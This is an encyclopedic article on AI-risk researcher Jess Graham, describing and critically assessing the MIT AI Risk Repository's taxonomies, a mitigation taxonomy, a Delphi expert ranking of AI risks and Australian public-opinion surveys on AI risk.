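# Jess Graham on cataloguing AI risks and surveying Australian public attitudes to them

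## Jess Graham and how the AI Risk Repository collects and classifies risks

Jess Graham is a researcher who classifies the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and measures what people think of them. She has an honours degree in psychological sciences from the University of Adelaide. She works at the University of Queensland, in Brisbane, and at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists her as a researcher, and its separate profile, *Jess Graham*, lists her as a research officer at Queensland. The Initiative is the FutureTech project that maintains the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks drawn from published frameworks.

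Graham's main work on AI is co-authored. It began with an Australian opinion survey, the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), in 2024, followed by the repository that August. She and her co-authors later published a taxonomy (a set of defined categories) of mitigations, the actions that reduce a risk's likelihood or impact, and a second SARA in 2025. *Patterns* published a journal version of the repository paper in March 2026. In June the University of Queensland (2026) announced a Delphi study, a survey of experts in several anonymous rounds, and named Graham as a co-author.

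The repository paper has ten authors, with Peter Slattery of FutureTech first. In the contribution statement of the journal version, *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) credit Graham with methodology, data collection and analysis, and credit others with the original idea and the first draft.

Four of those ten have also worked under the name Ready Research, a group that does behaviour science research on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Its academic arm operates from the University of Queensland under Michael Noetel, an associate professor there who is also one of the ten. Contributors to the EA Forum's *Ready Research* entry first described the group as volunteers, and later as a provider of research, training and communication services. Graham's documented link to the group is through colleagues, as she shares a university and several co-authors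 with it. The April 2025 revision of the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists Ready Research as an affiliation for Slattery, Alexander Saeri, Emily Grundy and Noetel, but only the University of Queensland for Graham.

### One word, several risks

People who write about AI risk often use one word for different things. One author uses "privacy" to discuss models that might leak personal details from their training data, and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. They also use different words for the same thing, such as "harms of AI", "AI ethics" and "social impacts". Slattery and colleagues call these confusions the jingle-jangle fallacies, a term from psychology.

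Because of this confusion, a developer who works from one framework can write a safety plan that covers only a handful of risks and believe it complete. An auditor and a company can disagree about whether a system poses a "privacy risk" because they are using different tests. Earlier reviews had not resolved the confusion. Most were narrative reviews, written without a systematic search of the literature, and the few systematic ones covered only generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). So the team set out to collect the existing lists and work out where they overlap.

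### Finding the frameworks

The researchers registered their protocol in April 2024 but later added two exclusion rules. A document qualified if its main purpose was to propose a classification of AI risks that applied across industries and places. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that contained words for AI, words for frameworks or reviews, and the word "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They left out papers about a single type of risk, sector or product, and papers that only discussed existing frameworks.

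These rules kept the work manageable, but they keep a hazard out of the database until it appears in a broad framework, even if specialists have described it thoroughly in a paper of its own.

Together with citation trails and experts' suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records, too many to read. Two reviewers therefore used ASReview, software that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and moves the likeliest papers to the front of the queue. They planned to stop once four conditions held:

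- they had found all four papers that they already knew to be important;
- they had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records;
- they had passed a tenth of the total;
- the last 50 records had contained nothing relevant.

The first condition failed because one of the four known papers was several thousand places down the queue, which the team attributes to a bug in the model. After they switched to a neural network, the paper appeared within the first two records.

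That is more reassuring about the repair than about the method, because the reviewers caught the fault only through a paper they already knew. They later re-screened some of the records they had rejected. But nobody read 9,343 of the records, and the stopping rules aim to catch 95% of the relevant ones.

The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Keyword searches of databases had found 21 of the 43, fewer than half. The team found another 13 by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. The team has since relied on suggestions from authors, other experts and a public web form to keep the collection current.

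### Copying out the risks

Five authors then copied the risks into a spreadsheet, with names, descriptions and page numbers. They kept each source's wording and grouping to avoid adding their own interpretation. This approach followed grounded theory, a tradition in qualitative research that builds concepts from the material.

Coding each risk as its source words it can misplace the blame. An author may hold developers responsible for a biased system but write that "the model generates" stereotypes, and the coder then has to record AI as the cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint and warn that including a risk does not mean endorsing its framing or significance.

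Each entry is a category or subcategory from an existing framework, so "privacy risks" and a data leak listed under that heading can count as two entries, and a hazard that appears in thirty frameworks counts as at least thirty. In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues refer at one point to 1,725 "distinct risks", which is an overstatement because 1,725 is the number of entries.

### Building two taxonomies

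The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to code their material against it. They then look for themes in whatever does not fit, revise the categories to include them, and repeat until the framework covers all the relevant material. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the starting framework influences how researchers interpret the material. Researchers begin with its categories and add new ones only for material that does not fit.

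Some source frameworks list causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and others list hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". The team could not map one kind of framework onto the other, so it made a taxonomy for each.

For causes, the starting point was Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which the team picked because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive. Yampolskiy combined two times (before or after deployment) with four sources of danger (on purpose, by mistake, the environment, or the AI system itself) to get eight pathways. Coders found "cause" too broad to apply consistently. After three rounds of revision they had the Causal Taxonomy, which has three variables:

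| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human; AI; other |
| Intent: whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional; unintentional; other |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Pre-deployment; post-deployment; other |

Each risk gets one value per variable. "Other" covers cases that are ambiguous or unspecified, or where two values apply. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean use by end users as well as developers.

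To classify harms, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The most common risks that did not fit it concerned failures and misbehaviour of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. The team revised the taxonomy into the Domain Taxonomy, which has seven domains and, since 2025, 24 subdomains. The percentages below are from the April 2025 preprint, when the database had 1,612 entries from 65 documents.

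| Domain | Example subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content | 15% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 12% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | 4% | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 71% |
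| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; competitive dynamics; governance failure | 19% | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of robustness; AI welfare and rights | 26% | 75% |

### Coding a risk

Three authors coded the original entries, with one author per entry, and discussed some cases as a group. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author has extracted and coded the additions since the second version, again referring unclear cases to the team. Many risks belong to more than one domain. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, and the coder has to choose the closer fit.

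If a person uses a released model to help design a pathogen, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is post-deployment. The domain is malicious actors and misuse, and the subdomain is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. This subdomain is numbered 4.2 in the papers but 4.3 on the repository's page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The case is typical of the subdomain, since in the April 2025 data coders marked 76% of the subdomain's entries as human-caused, 85% as intentional and 88% as post-deployment.

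A framework could instead describe the same danger as a model's ability to guide somebody through making a weapon. A coder would probably file that under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the seventh domain, where 91% of entries have AI as the entity. The change in wording alone would give the danger a different cause and domain in the repository.

### From 777 entries to 1,725

The team posted the first version, *The AI Risk Repository*, on 14 August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Version 2, that December, added 13 frameworks and about 300 entries. Version 3, in April 2025, added nine frameworks, about 600 entries and a subdomain called multi-agent risks, which covers harms from AI systems interacting with one another.

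The new subdomain draws on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, and one of their examples shows why the repository needed it. Driving models trained on American and on Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. Testing either model alone might well reveal no problem.

Version 4, released in December 2025, added nine frameworks, bringing the repository to 74 frameworks and 1,725 entries, the totals given in the March 2026 article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement, *Repository Update* (2025), reported about 200 new categories, but the published totals before and after the update differ by only 113. The Initiative's guide to its site lists no later version.

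In December 2024 the team planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025. It published two that year and now describes its review cycle as biannual. The team has also been accepting a smaller share of the suggestions it receives. Up to March 2025 it received 44 and accepted 22; between then and December it received 78 and accepted nine. Fewer broad new frameworks may be appearing, or more people may be suggesting papers that do not meet the criteria.

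### What the frameworks talk about

In the newest version, coders could place 1,480 of the 1,725 entries in the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 in the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. For example, one entry consisted of the words "governance - regulation".

The source frameworks attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans (37% in one passage of the article), with the remainder under "other". They present 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment and 13% before it, while a quarter span both phases or have no stated time. In the April 2025 data, the most common combination of these variables was a human acting intentionally after deployment, at 18% of risks, followed by an AI system causing unintended harm after deployment, at 15%.

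The domains of AI system safety and of socioeconomic and environmental harm each appear in over 75% of the documents. AI welfare and rights (how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient) appears in two documents (3%), and multi-agent risks appear in 7%. In April 2025, only 16% of documents discussed the loss of a shared sense of reality, 17% discussed systems that work worse for some groups of people, and 21% discussed competitive races between developers. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Anyone who uses a single framework as a checklist is therefore likely to miss most of what the others contain.

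These percentages describe what the frameworks contain. Several things besides importance affect them, so they are not a ranking of dangers.

The number of entries on a subject depends partly on how finely an author divides it. In April 2025, toxic content made up 8% of all entries but appeared in only 33% of documents, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 5% of entries and appeared in 57% of documents. Counting entries therefore makes toxic content look like the bigger concern, even though far fewer documents mention it. Long frameworks also contribute far more entries than short ones. The nine frameworks added in Version 3 supplied roughly a third of the database.

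Counting documents instead of entries helps, but the documents are not independent of each other. Weidinger and colleagues' papers from 2021, 2022 and 2023 count as three documents, and the first two cover exactly the same 13 subdomains.

The percentages also change when the collection changes. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that, at launch, 51% of risks had AI as the cause and 34% had humans. That 17-point gap has since shrunk to four points, most likely because the team added 31 frameworks whose authors phrase things differently. ITPro's reporter summed up the launch figures as "it's the machine's fault", but the figures cannot support that conclusion.

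The authors are careful to say that the right balance between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review does not contain. They are less careful when they suggest that regulators might address the 37% of risks caused by humans through training requirements and the 42% caused by AI through technical standards. This is a reasonable way to filter the database, but not a reasonable guide to dividing up effort. Their claim that the mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable, is weaker still, because the database has no measure of how manageable any risk is. The team needed a separate Delphi study to assess severity, which drew on 272 experts according to Noetel's University of Queensland profile, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*.

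### Limitations the authors state

The repository is limited by the documents it draws on, and will lack any risk that all of them overlooked. Slattery and colleagues report in the preprint that only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and that 25 did not describe their methods in any detail. Most focused on language models rather than, for example, AI agents.

The repository also depends heavily on individual judgement. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, and the authors accept that doing both in duplicate would reduce error and bias. They report agreement only on which documents to include: 21 of 23 records in a trial of the screening, and full agreement on a tenth of the full texts. They have no equivalent figure for the coding, where the pathogen example suggests that two careful people could differ. The team also hasn't formally studied whether outsiders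 can apply the taxonomies consistently to new risks. That seems the most important test still to do, because the project is meant to provide a shared vocabulary.

Other limitations come from keeping the categories simple. The options for cause are human, AI and "other", so the many harms that arise from people and AI systems together are classed as "other". Developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles, so a line between before and after deployment is often artificial. The database also does not show how risks interact, or separate a condition that may lead to harm, such as a poorly trained system, from the harm itself.

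The repository's upkeep depends on continued institutional support. If the team can no longer maintain it, they have promised to state on the website that it has become a static archive.

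## Classifying mitigations, ranking risks and using the repository

The repository lists AI risks. The team also built a second database, of mitigations, and a taxonomy for sorting them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Graham is the third of the paper's seven authors.

### Collecting the mitigations

The team chose documents by purposive sampling instead of repeating the repository's systematic search. This meant picking sources that looked informative rather than trying to find every one that qualified. The team began with some documents it already considered eligible, followed their references, and looked for other work by prominent people and organisations. It screened the candidates informally and kept 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a draft of the European Union's code of practice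 for general-purpose AI, and a California AI safety bill that never became law.

This is quick but hard to reproduce, since another team might judge different documents to be prominent. It also gives a few documents a lot of weight. The 13 documents yielded 831 mitigations, with ten from the California bill and 45% from two others: a guide to generative AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (203) and a British government paper on safety processes for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (170).

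The authors tried using language models to extract the mitigations. When they compared the results with their own extractions, they found that the models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or left some out, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because an author checked every suggestion anyway.

To build the taxonomy, the authors took the mitigations from four documents and tried grouping them in several ways:

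- by stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk;
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use;
- by who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it;
- by the risk it addresses;
- by whether it changes the technical system or people's behaviour.

A mixture of the second and last groupings covered the most mitigations, so the authors used it as their first draft. Three times, they looked at what didn't fit, revised the categories and tried them on a new document. Because they set aside the grouping by risk, readers can't look up a risk in the taxonomy to find its mitigations.

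### What the documents recommend

The final taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories, and 815 of the 831 mitigations fit into it.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategories | Smallest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125); board structure and oversight (35) | Conflict of interest protections (8) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38); model and infrastructure security (32) | Model alignment (9) |
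| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127); data governance (57) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44); system documentation (37) | Third-party system access; user rights and recourse (19 each) |

Testing and auditing mitigations outnumber those for model alignment (technical methods for making AI systems follow human values and intentions) by 14 to one. As with the repository's entries, the count depends partly on how finely authors divide a subject. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't show importance or adoption, and they don't say whether the rarer mitigations are neglected or just seldom mentioned.

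"Risk management" appears in all 13 documents, but its meaning varies. Most definitions cover identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some add rules and organisational culture, and others add monitoring after release. In a 2023 survey of experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. People also disagree about which methods count as "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and about who should do it.

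The taxonomy doesn't solve this. The authors acknowledge that its definition of risk management is broad enough to overlap with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and post-deployment monitoring. A coder could reasonably file a pre-release risk assessment under either risk management or testing.

Some of the 16 leftover mitigations, such as "safety-first culture" and "avoiding hype", are hard to turn into a definite action. Another, the creation of national institutes to research AI risks, is a government action with no obvious place among the categories. The source documents mostly concern companies that build or deploy advanced AI. At least one leftover looks like a coding error. Designing models so that it costs too much to retrain them for malicious purposes would seem to fit under model safety engineering.

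The larger gaps are in the data. The database has nothing on how well the mitigations work, what they cost or how they affect one another. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly and four don't. The authors call a full mapping of mitigations to risks a critical next step.

### Comparing the taxonomy with real incidents

An outside group has checked the taxonomy against what people do after an AI system causes harm. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract the responses, and found at least one in about 6,900 articles. They added four categories to the taxonomy to classify these responses: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial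 and market measures, and denial. The subcategories they added account for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database.

Much of this apparently huge gap in the original taxonomy comes from a difference in purpose. Saeri's team collected actions that an organisation can plan in advance to reduce a risk, and denying responsibility doesn't reduce one. Popchanovska and colleagues also point out that news reports cover lawsuits more than unannounced engineering fixes. They accept that some of their additions overlap with the original taxonomy, which already included emergency shutdowns. Their more useful finding is that many of the visible responses come from courts, regulators and markets, whose actions have no separate categories in the original taxonomy.

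### Asking experts to rank the risks

Slattery's team called for research on how likely and how severe the risks are in *The AI Risk Repository*. When the repository launched in 2024, ITPro reported that outside experts would rank the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries.

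Graham is the second of 188 authors, many of whom were also on the panel. The contribution statement credits Graham with software, data curation, investigation, formal analysis, project administration, and review and editing. It credits other members of the core team with the concept, the methodology and the first draft.

The team recruited experts by inviting people from its own database, asking them to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form, and approaching professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of those who gave details, 68% were men and 79% were in North America or Europe.

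The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. It reviewed the design but, according to the authors, did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Two authors work at the bank. The paper credits them with investigation, review and editing, as it does everyone outside the core team.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their area of expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

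In later rounds, panellists saw charts of the earlier answers, along with anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of them, and could revise their ratings. Some argued with each other, and one complained that other experts were ignoring how often users goad chatbots into producing toxic content.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something the scale treated as equivalent in one of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest mean severity:

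| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

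With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. All 24 stayed above 5%, including AI welfare, which the charts omit because the severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system.

The order within the top five means very little, as only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The panel's worries were also spread out. When the team asked everyone to choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but 20th by severity.

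### What the percentages mean

The 21.5% in the first row of the table is the chance of harm at a level that covers either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which amounts to $100,000 per death. The team originally set the dollar threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because estimates put some existing damage above that.

One panellist who rated discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, enough to count as "catastrophic" even with nowhere near a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that panellists may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

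The figures are also averages of people's beliefs. The 95% interval around 21.5% measures the uncertainty in the panel's average, and it would stay narrow even if the whole panel were wrong in the same direction. The panel's estimates may be too high. Its members are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Worried people may also be more likely to volunteer, and each panellist rated only risks in their own field. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

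The paper says its estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since 20% and 2% would count as agreeing.

The authors also rule out combining the risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, such as by calculating that 18 risks, each with an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, give an 85% chance of at least one. They do so because they didn't ask about joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

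They are less careful when they turn to policy. In a footnote they say that the percentages are not calibrated real-world frequencies and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. But they then argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing American dam-safety guidelines. That comparison is valid only if the 10% is something like a real frequency. The project's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, changes "many" frameworks to "most established" ones.

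Comparisons between risks are safer, though still rough. Experts rated every risk as less severe under pragmatic mitigations, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that started high. They may think those risks are easier to reduce, or the estimates may just have had more room to fall. The team deliberately kept the scenario description short, so experts may also have imagined quite different policies.

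### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel also rated seven groups for vulnerability and responsibility. It judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI decisions, whether or not they use AI) to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Providers of computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. Among industries, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

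These ratings are more reliable than the probabilities because they don't depend on the severity scale. But "responsibility" combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, so a regulator and a developer could get the same score for different reasons.

One dissenting panellist compared AI to a knife and argued that users should carry more responsibility than the makers of a general-purpose tool. The authors think disagreements like this are mostly about values, so more data wouldn't settle them. Of the 227 panellists whose type of employer the paper lists, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, so the panel was largely assigning responsibility to other people.

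The paper defines consensus inconsistently. Both the main text and the supplement require 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median, but the main text also requires more than 60% of ratings to equal the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%.

### Who uses the repository

Much of the evidence that people use the repository comes from the project itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and more than 360 citations, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. It also publishes testimonials. In one, Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, an AI governance company, says the firm built its Harmonized Controls Framework partly on the repository and the mitigation taxonomy. In another, Madhu Srikumar of the nonprofit Partnership on AI says the repository makes it possible to map real incidents and track patterns.

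These claims are specific and come from named people, but those people are close to the project. Eisenberg and Srikumar both co-authored the Delphi study. Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the International AI Safety Reports, also wrote a testimonial. Eisenberg was also first author of one of the 13 documents behind the mitigation taxonomy, and that document uses the repository's wording for at least one risk. Some of the influence is therefore circular, because a Credo framework drew on the repository, the mitigation database drew on that framework, and a later Credo framework drew on the database.

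The AI Incident Tracker uses the repository's categories to sort reports from the separate AI Incident Database. Simon Mylius, a researcher at the Initiative, developed the tracker, and the Initiative hosts it.

There is better evidence from people who have built the work into their own tools or research. IBM's *Concepts* page lists the repository among the taxonomies in AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's open-source collection of governance tools. In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) explain that a user describes what an AI application is for, and the software estimates the risks and suggests mitigations. Elizabeth Daly, a co-author of that paper, also co-authored the Delphi study, so even this use has a link to the project. The extension of the mitigation taxonomy by Popchanovska and colleagues, who have no stated tie to the project, is another documented use. These examples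 show that people build on the repository in tools and research, but not that a company or regulator has made a different decision because of it.

### Criticism and rival classifications

The most detailed criticism comes from an auditing firm with its own taxonomy. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) call the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". They object that it contains duplicates and has too many entries for an auditor deciding what to test. They also object that it lists mechanisms such as dataset bias alongside harms such as discriminatory outcomes and root causes such as a lack of diversity among developers. They accept that these problems come with being comprehensive and don't call them flaws in a review of this kind.

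Their example shows how much work remains after somebody names a risk. It covers leaks of personal data and uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4 that was given text containing email addresses. The model disclosed none of the addresses when asked directly, 51% after seeing one example of a disclosure, and 84% after three. That result is an E, the worst grade, on the firm's severity scale. The repository has a category for this risk but no test, measurement or grade.

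This is a fair point, but Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its own scoring thresholds private. In its comparison of frameworks, Galdon Clavell and colleagues also found no match in the repository for their agentic AI category, which covers systems that plan and act with little supervision. This is odd, because part of that category is about failures among interacting agents, and the repository has had a subdomain for multi-agent risks since 2025.

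IBM's rival classification is easier to reconcile with the repository. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents the company's list as one of several, alongside the repository. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), IBM sorts risks by origin: training data, inference (when a model is running), output, non-technical sources and agents. That suits a developer checking a system one stage at a time. A regulator interested in privacy would probably prefer the repository's Domain Taxonomy, which groups privacy risks together.

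*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit comments instead of published frameworks and compares it with the repository's subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy only partly covered dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, two of the three risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe, and didn't cover AI welfare at all. The gaps may exist because experts see dangers that Reddit users have not yet run into, or because the published frameworks reflect their writers' particular interests.

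## How the SARA surveys measured Australian attitudes to AI risk

Reddit comments show what some people choose to write about, but finding out how many others share their worries requires putting the same questions to a sample that resembles the population. Graham and her colleagues ran such a survey in Australia in early 2024, the first Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). The project took three people about two weeks of full-time work. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) described the results for general readers in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, published in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research.

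### The sample and the census weighting

Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, the team surveyed 1,141 adults living in Australia. The respondents belonged to the Online Research Unit's panel, a standing pool of people who answer online surveys. Quotas kept the sample close to the national mix of genders, age groups, and states and territories.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the work. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a possible cause of global catastrophe. Noetel chairs Effective Altruism Australia, according to his University of Queensland profile. Researchers with an interest in catastrophic risk chose the questions, so the wording deserves a close look, though these ties don't change who was on the panel.

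The quotas did not cover education, which could distort the results if graduates think differently about AI. The team adjusted for this with multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which estimates opinion within demographic groups and weights the groups by their census size.

Poststratification, the simpler half of the method, weights each group in a sample by its share of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a sample hold degrees, and that 70% of these graduates agree with some statement, compared with 90% of the non-graduates. The raw figure is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%. If only 30% of the population hold degrees, the weighted figure is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90% = 84%.

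SARA's weights combined sex, age, state or territory, and education, using the 2021 census. Combining these characteristics makes the groups tiny. Five age bands and four levels of education, for example, would produce 320 groups with fewer than four respondents each on average, and some groups would be empty. The multilevel regression handles this by estimating how answers vary with each characteristic across the whole sample. For a group with few members, such as older Tasmanian women with degrees, the model relies mostly on answers from similar people.

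The method can't correct for anything the weights leave out. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other Australians of the same age, sex and education, the estimates will be biased. The estimates also have a sampling error, which for 1,141 people is about three percentage points either way on an evenly split question.

### The 2024 results

About four in ten Australians supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten thought AI would do more good than harm, and another four in ten thought the opposite.

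The team also asked about 14 possible harms. Respondents were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and not aligned with human values. They also worried about AI taking jobs, enabling cyberattacks, operating autonomous weapons and failing in critical infrastructure. They were least concerned about surveillance and about bias in automated decisions.

That order surprised some early readers, who had expected present-day problems such as bias to rank higher. This may be partly because the top item is so broad. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical advice and someone who fears losing control of a superintelligent machine can both be very concerned about "unsafe" AI, while the item on bias covers only that one concern.

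The question about government has a similar problem. Respondents picked their top three priorities for the Australian government, and "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. "Dangerous" is a much lower bar than "catastrophic", so some who chose this option may not have had catastrophe in mind. Preventing human extinction was a separate option, and at least a quarter of respondents chose it. At least a quarter also chose each of safety audits before release, legal liability for AI companies, fewer job losses and labels on AI-generated content.

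The figure in the article's headline comes from a different kind of question. About 80% agreed that the world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction, "alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording follows a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which many AI researchers and company leaders signed. In the article, Noetel and colleagues paraphrase extinction as "catastrophic risks" and "alongside" as "on par with". This changes the meaning, because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, and a person can put AI on the same list as nuclear war without thinking that it deserves equal attention. Respondents could also agree without giving up any other priority, whereas choosing three priorities meant leaving others out.

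In the article, Noetel and colleagues report that 86% wanted a new government body for AI, like the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines in Australia. The team's briefing on the survey gives nine in ten, consistent with rounding. The figures on whether Australia should lead international work on AI are harder to reconcile. The briefing gives eight in ten, the article gives nine in ten, and the advocacy group Good Ancestors gives 94% in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, perhaps because it used another survey or counted undecided people differently. All three figures show a large majority, but they differ too much for any one to be treated as exact.

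It is also unclear how much the public cares whether the regulator is new. In a Melbourne Business School study, 77% of Australians agreed that AI regulation was necessary, and 80% expected oversight by the government and existing regulators. People may want somebody to be in charge and agree to whichever arrangement a survey describes.

About two-thirds of SARA respondents would support a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. Only three in ten opposed AI development, so more than a third of Australians must support a pause without opposing its development altogether.

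Respondents ranked AI as the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroids. About one in three thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause extinction within 50 years.

### Did the questions create the concern?

When the team posted these results online, one reader worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. The reader found it suspicious that the answers resembled the views of specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and said they seemed inconsistent with the support for developing AI.

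One of the researchers replied that the results were less surprising than they seemed, because members of the public had also given high estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise in which their figure for AI was about 5%. The researcher added that most people, the researcher included, are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The reader answered that SARA's results seemed to imply a figure well above 5%. That's a fair reading, since few people would call a 5% chance "moderately likely". But if people can't judge small probabilities, that's a reason to put little weight on the one-in-three figure rather than to defend it.

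The researcher suggested that the apparent contradiction arises because people like technology but want the government to protect them from the biggest threats. Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons, and both positions can come from wanting to be safe. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the large group of people who would pause AI but don't oppose it.

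Graham conceded that the questions had not made clear what people would lose if the government put safety first. The team didn't know whether explaining this would have changed the answers.

### SARA 2025

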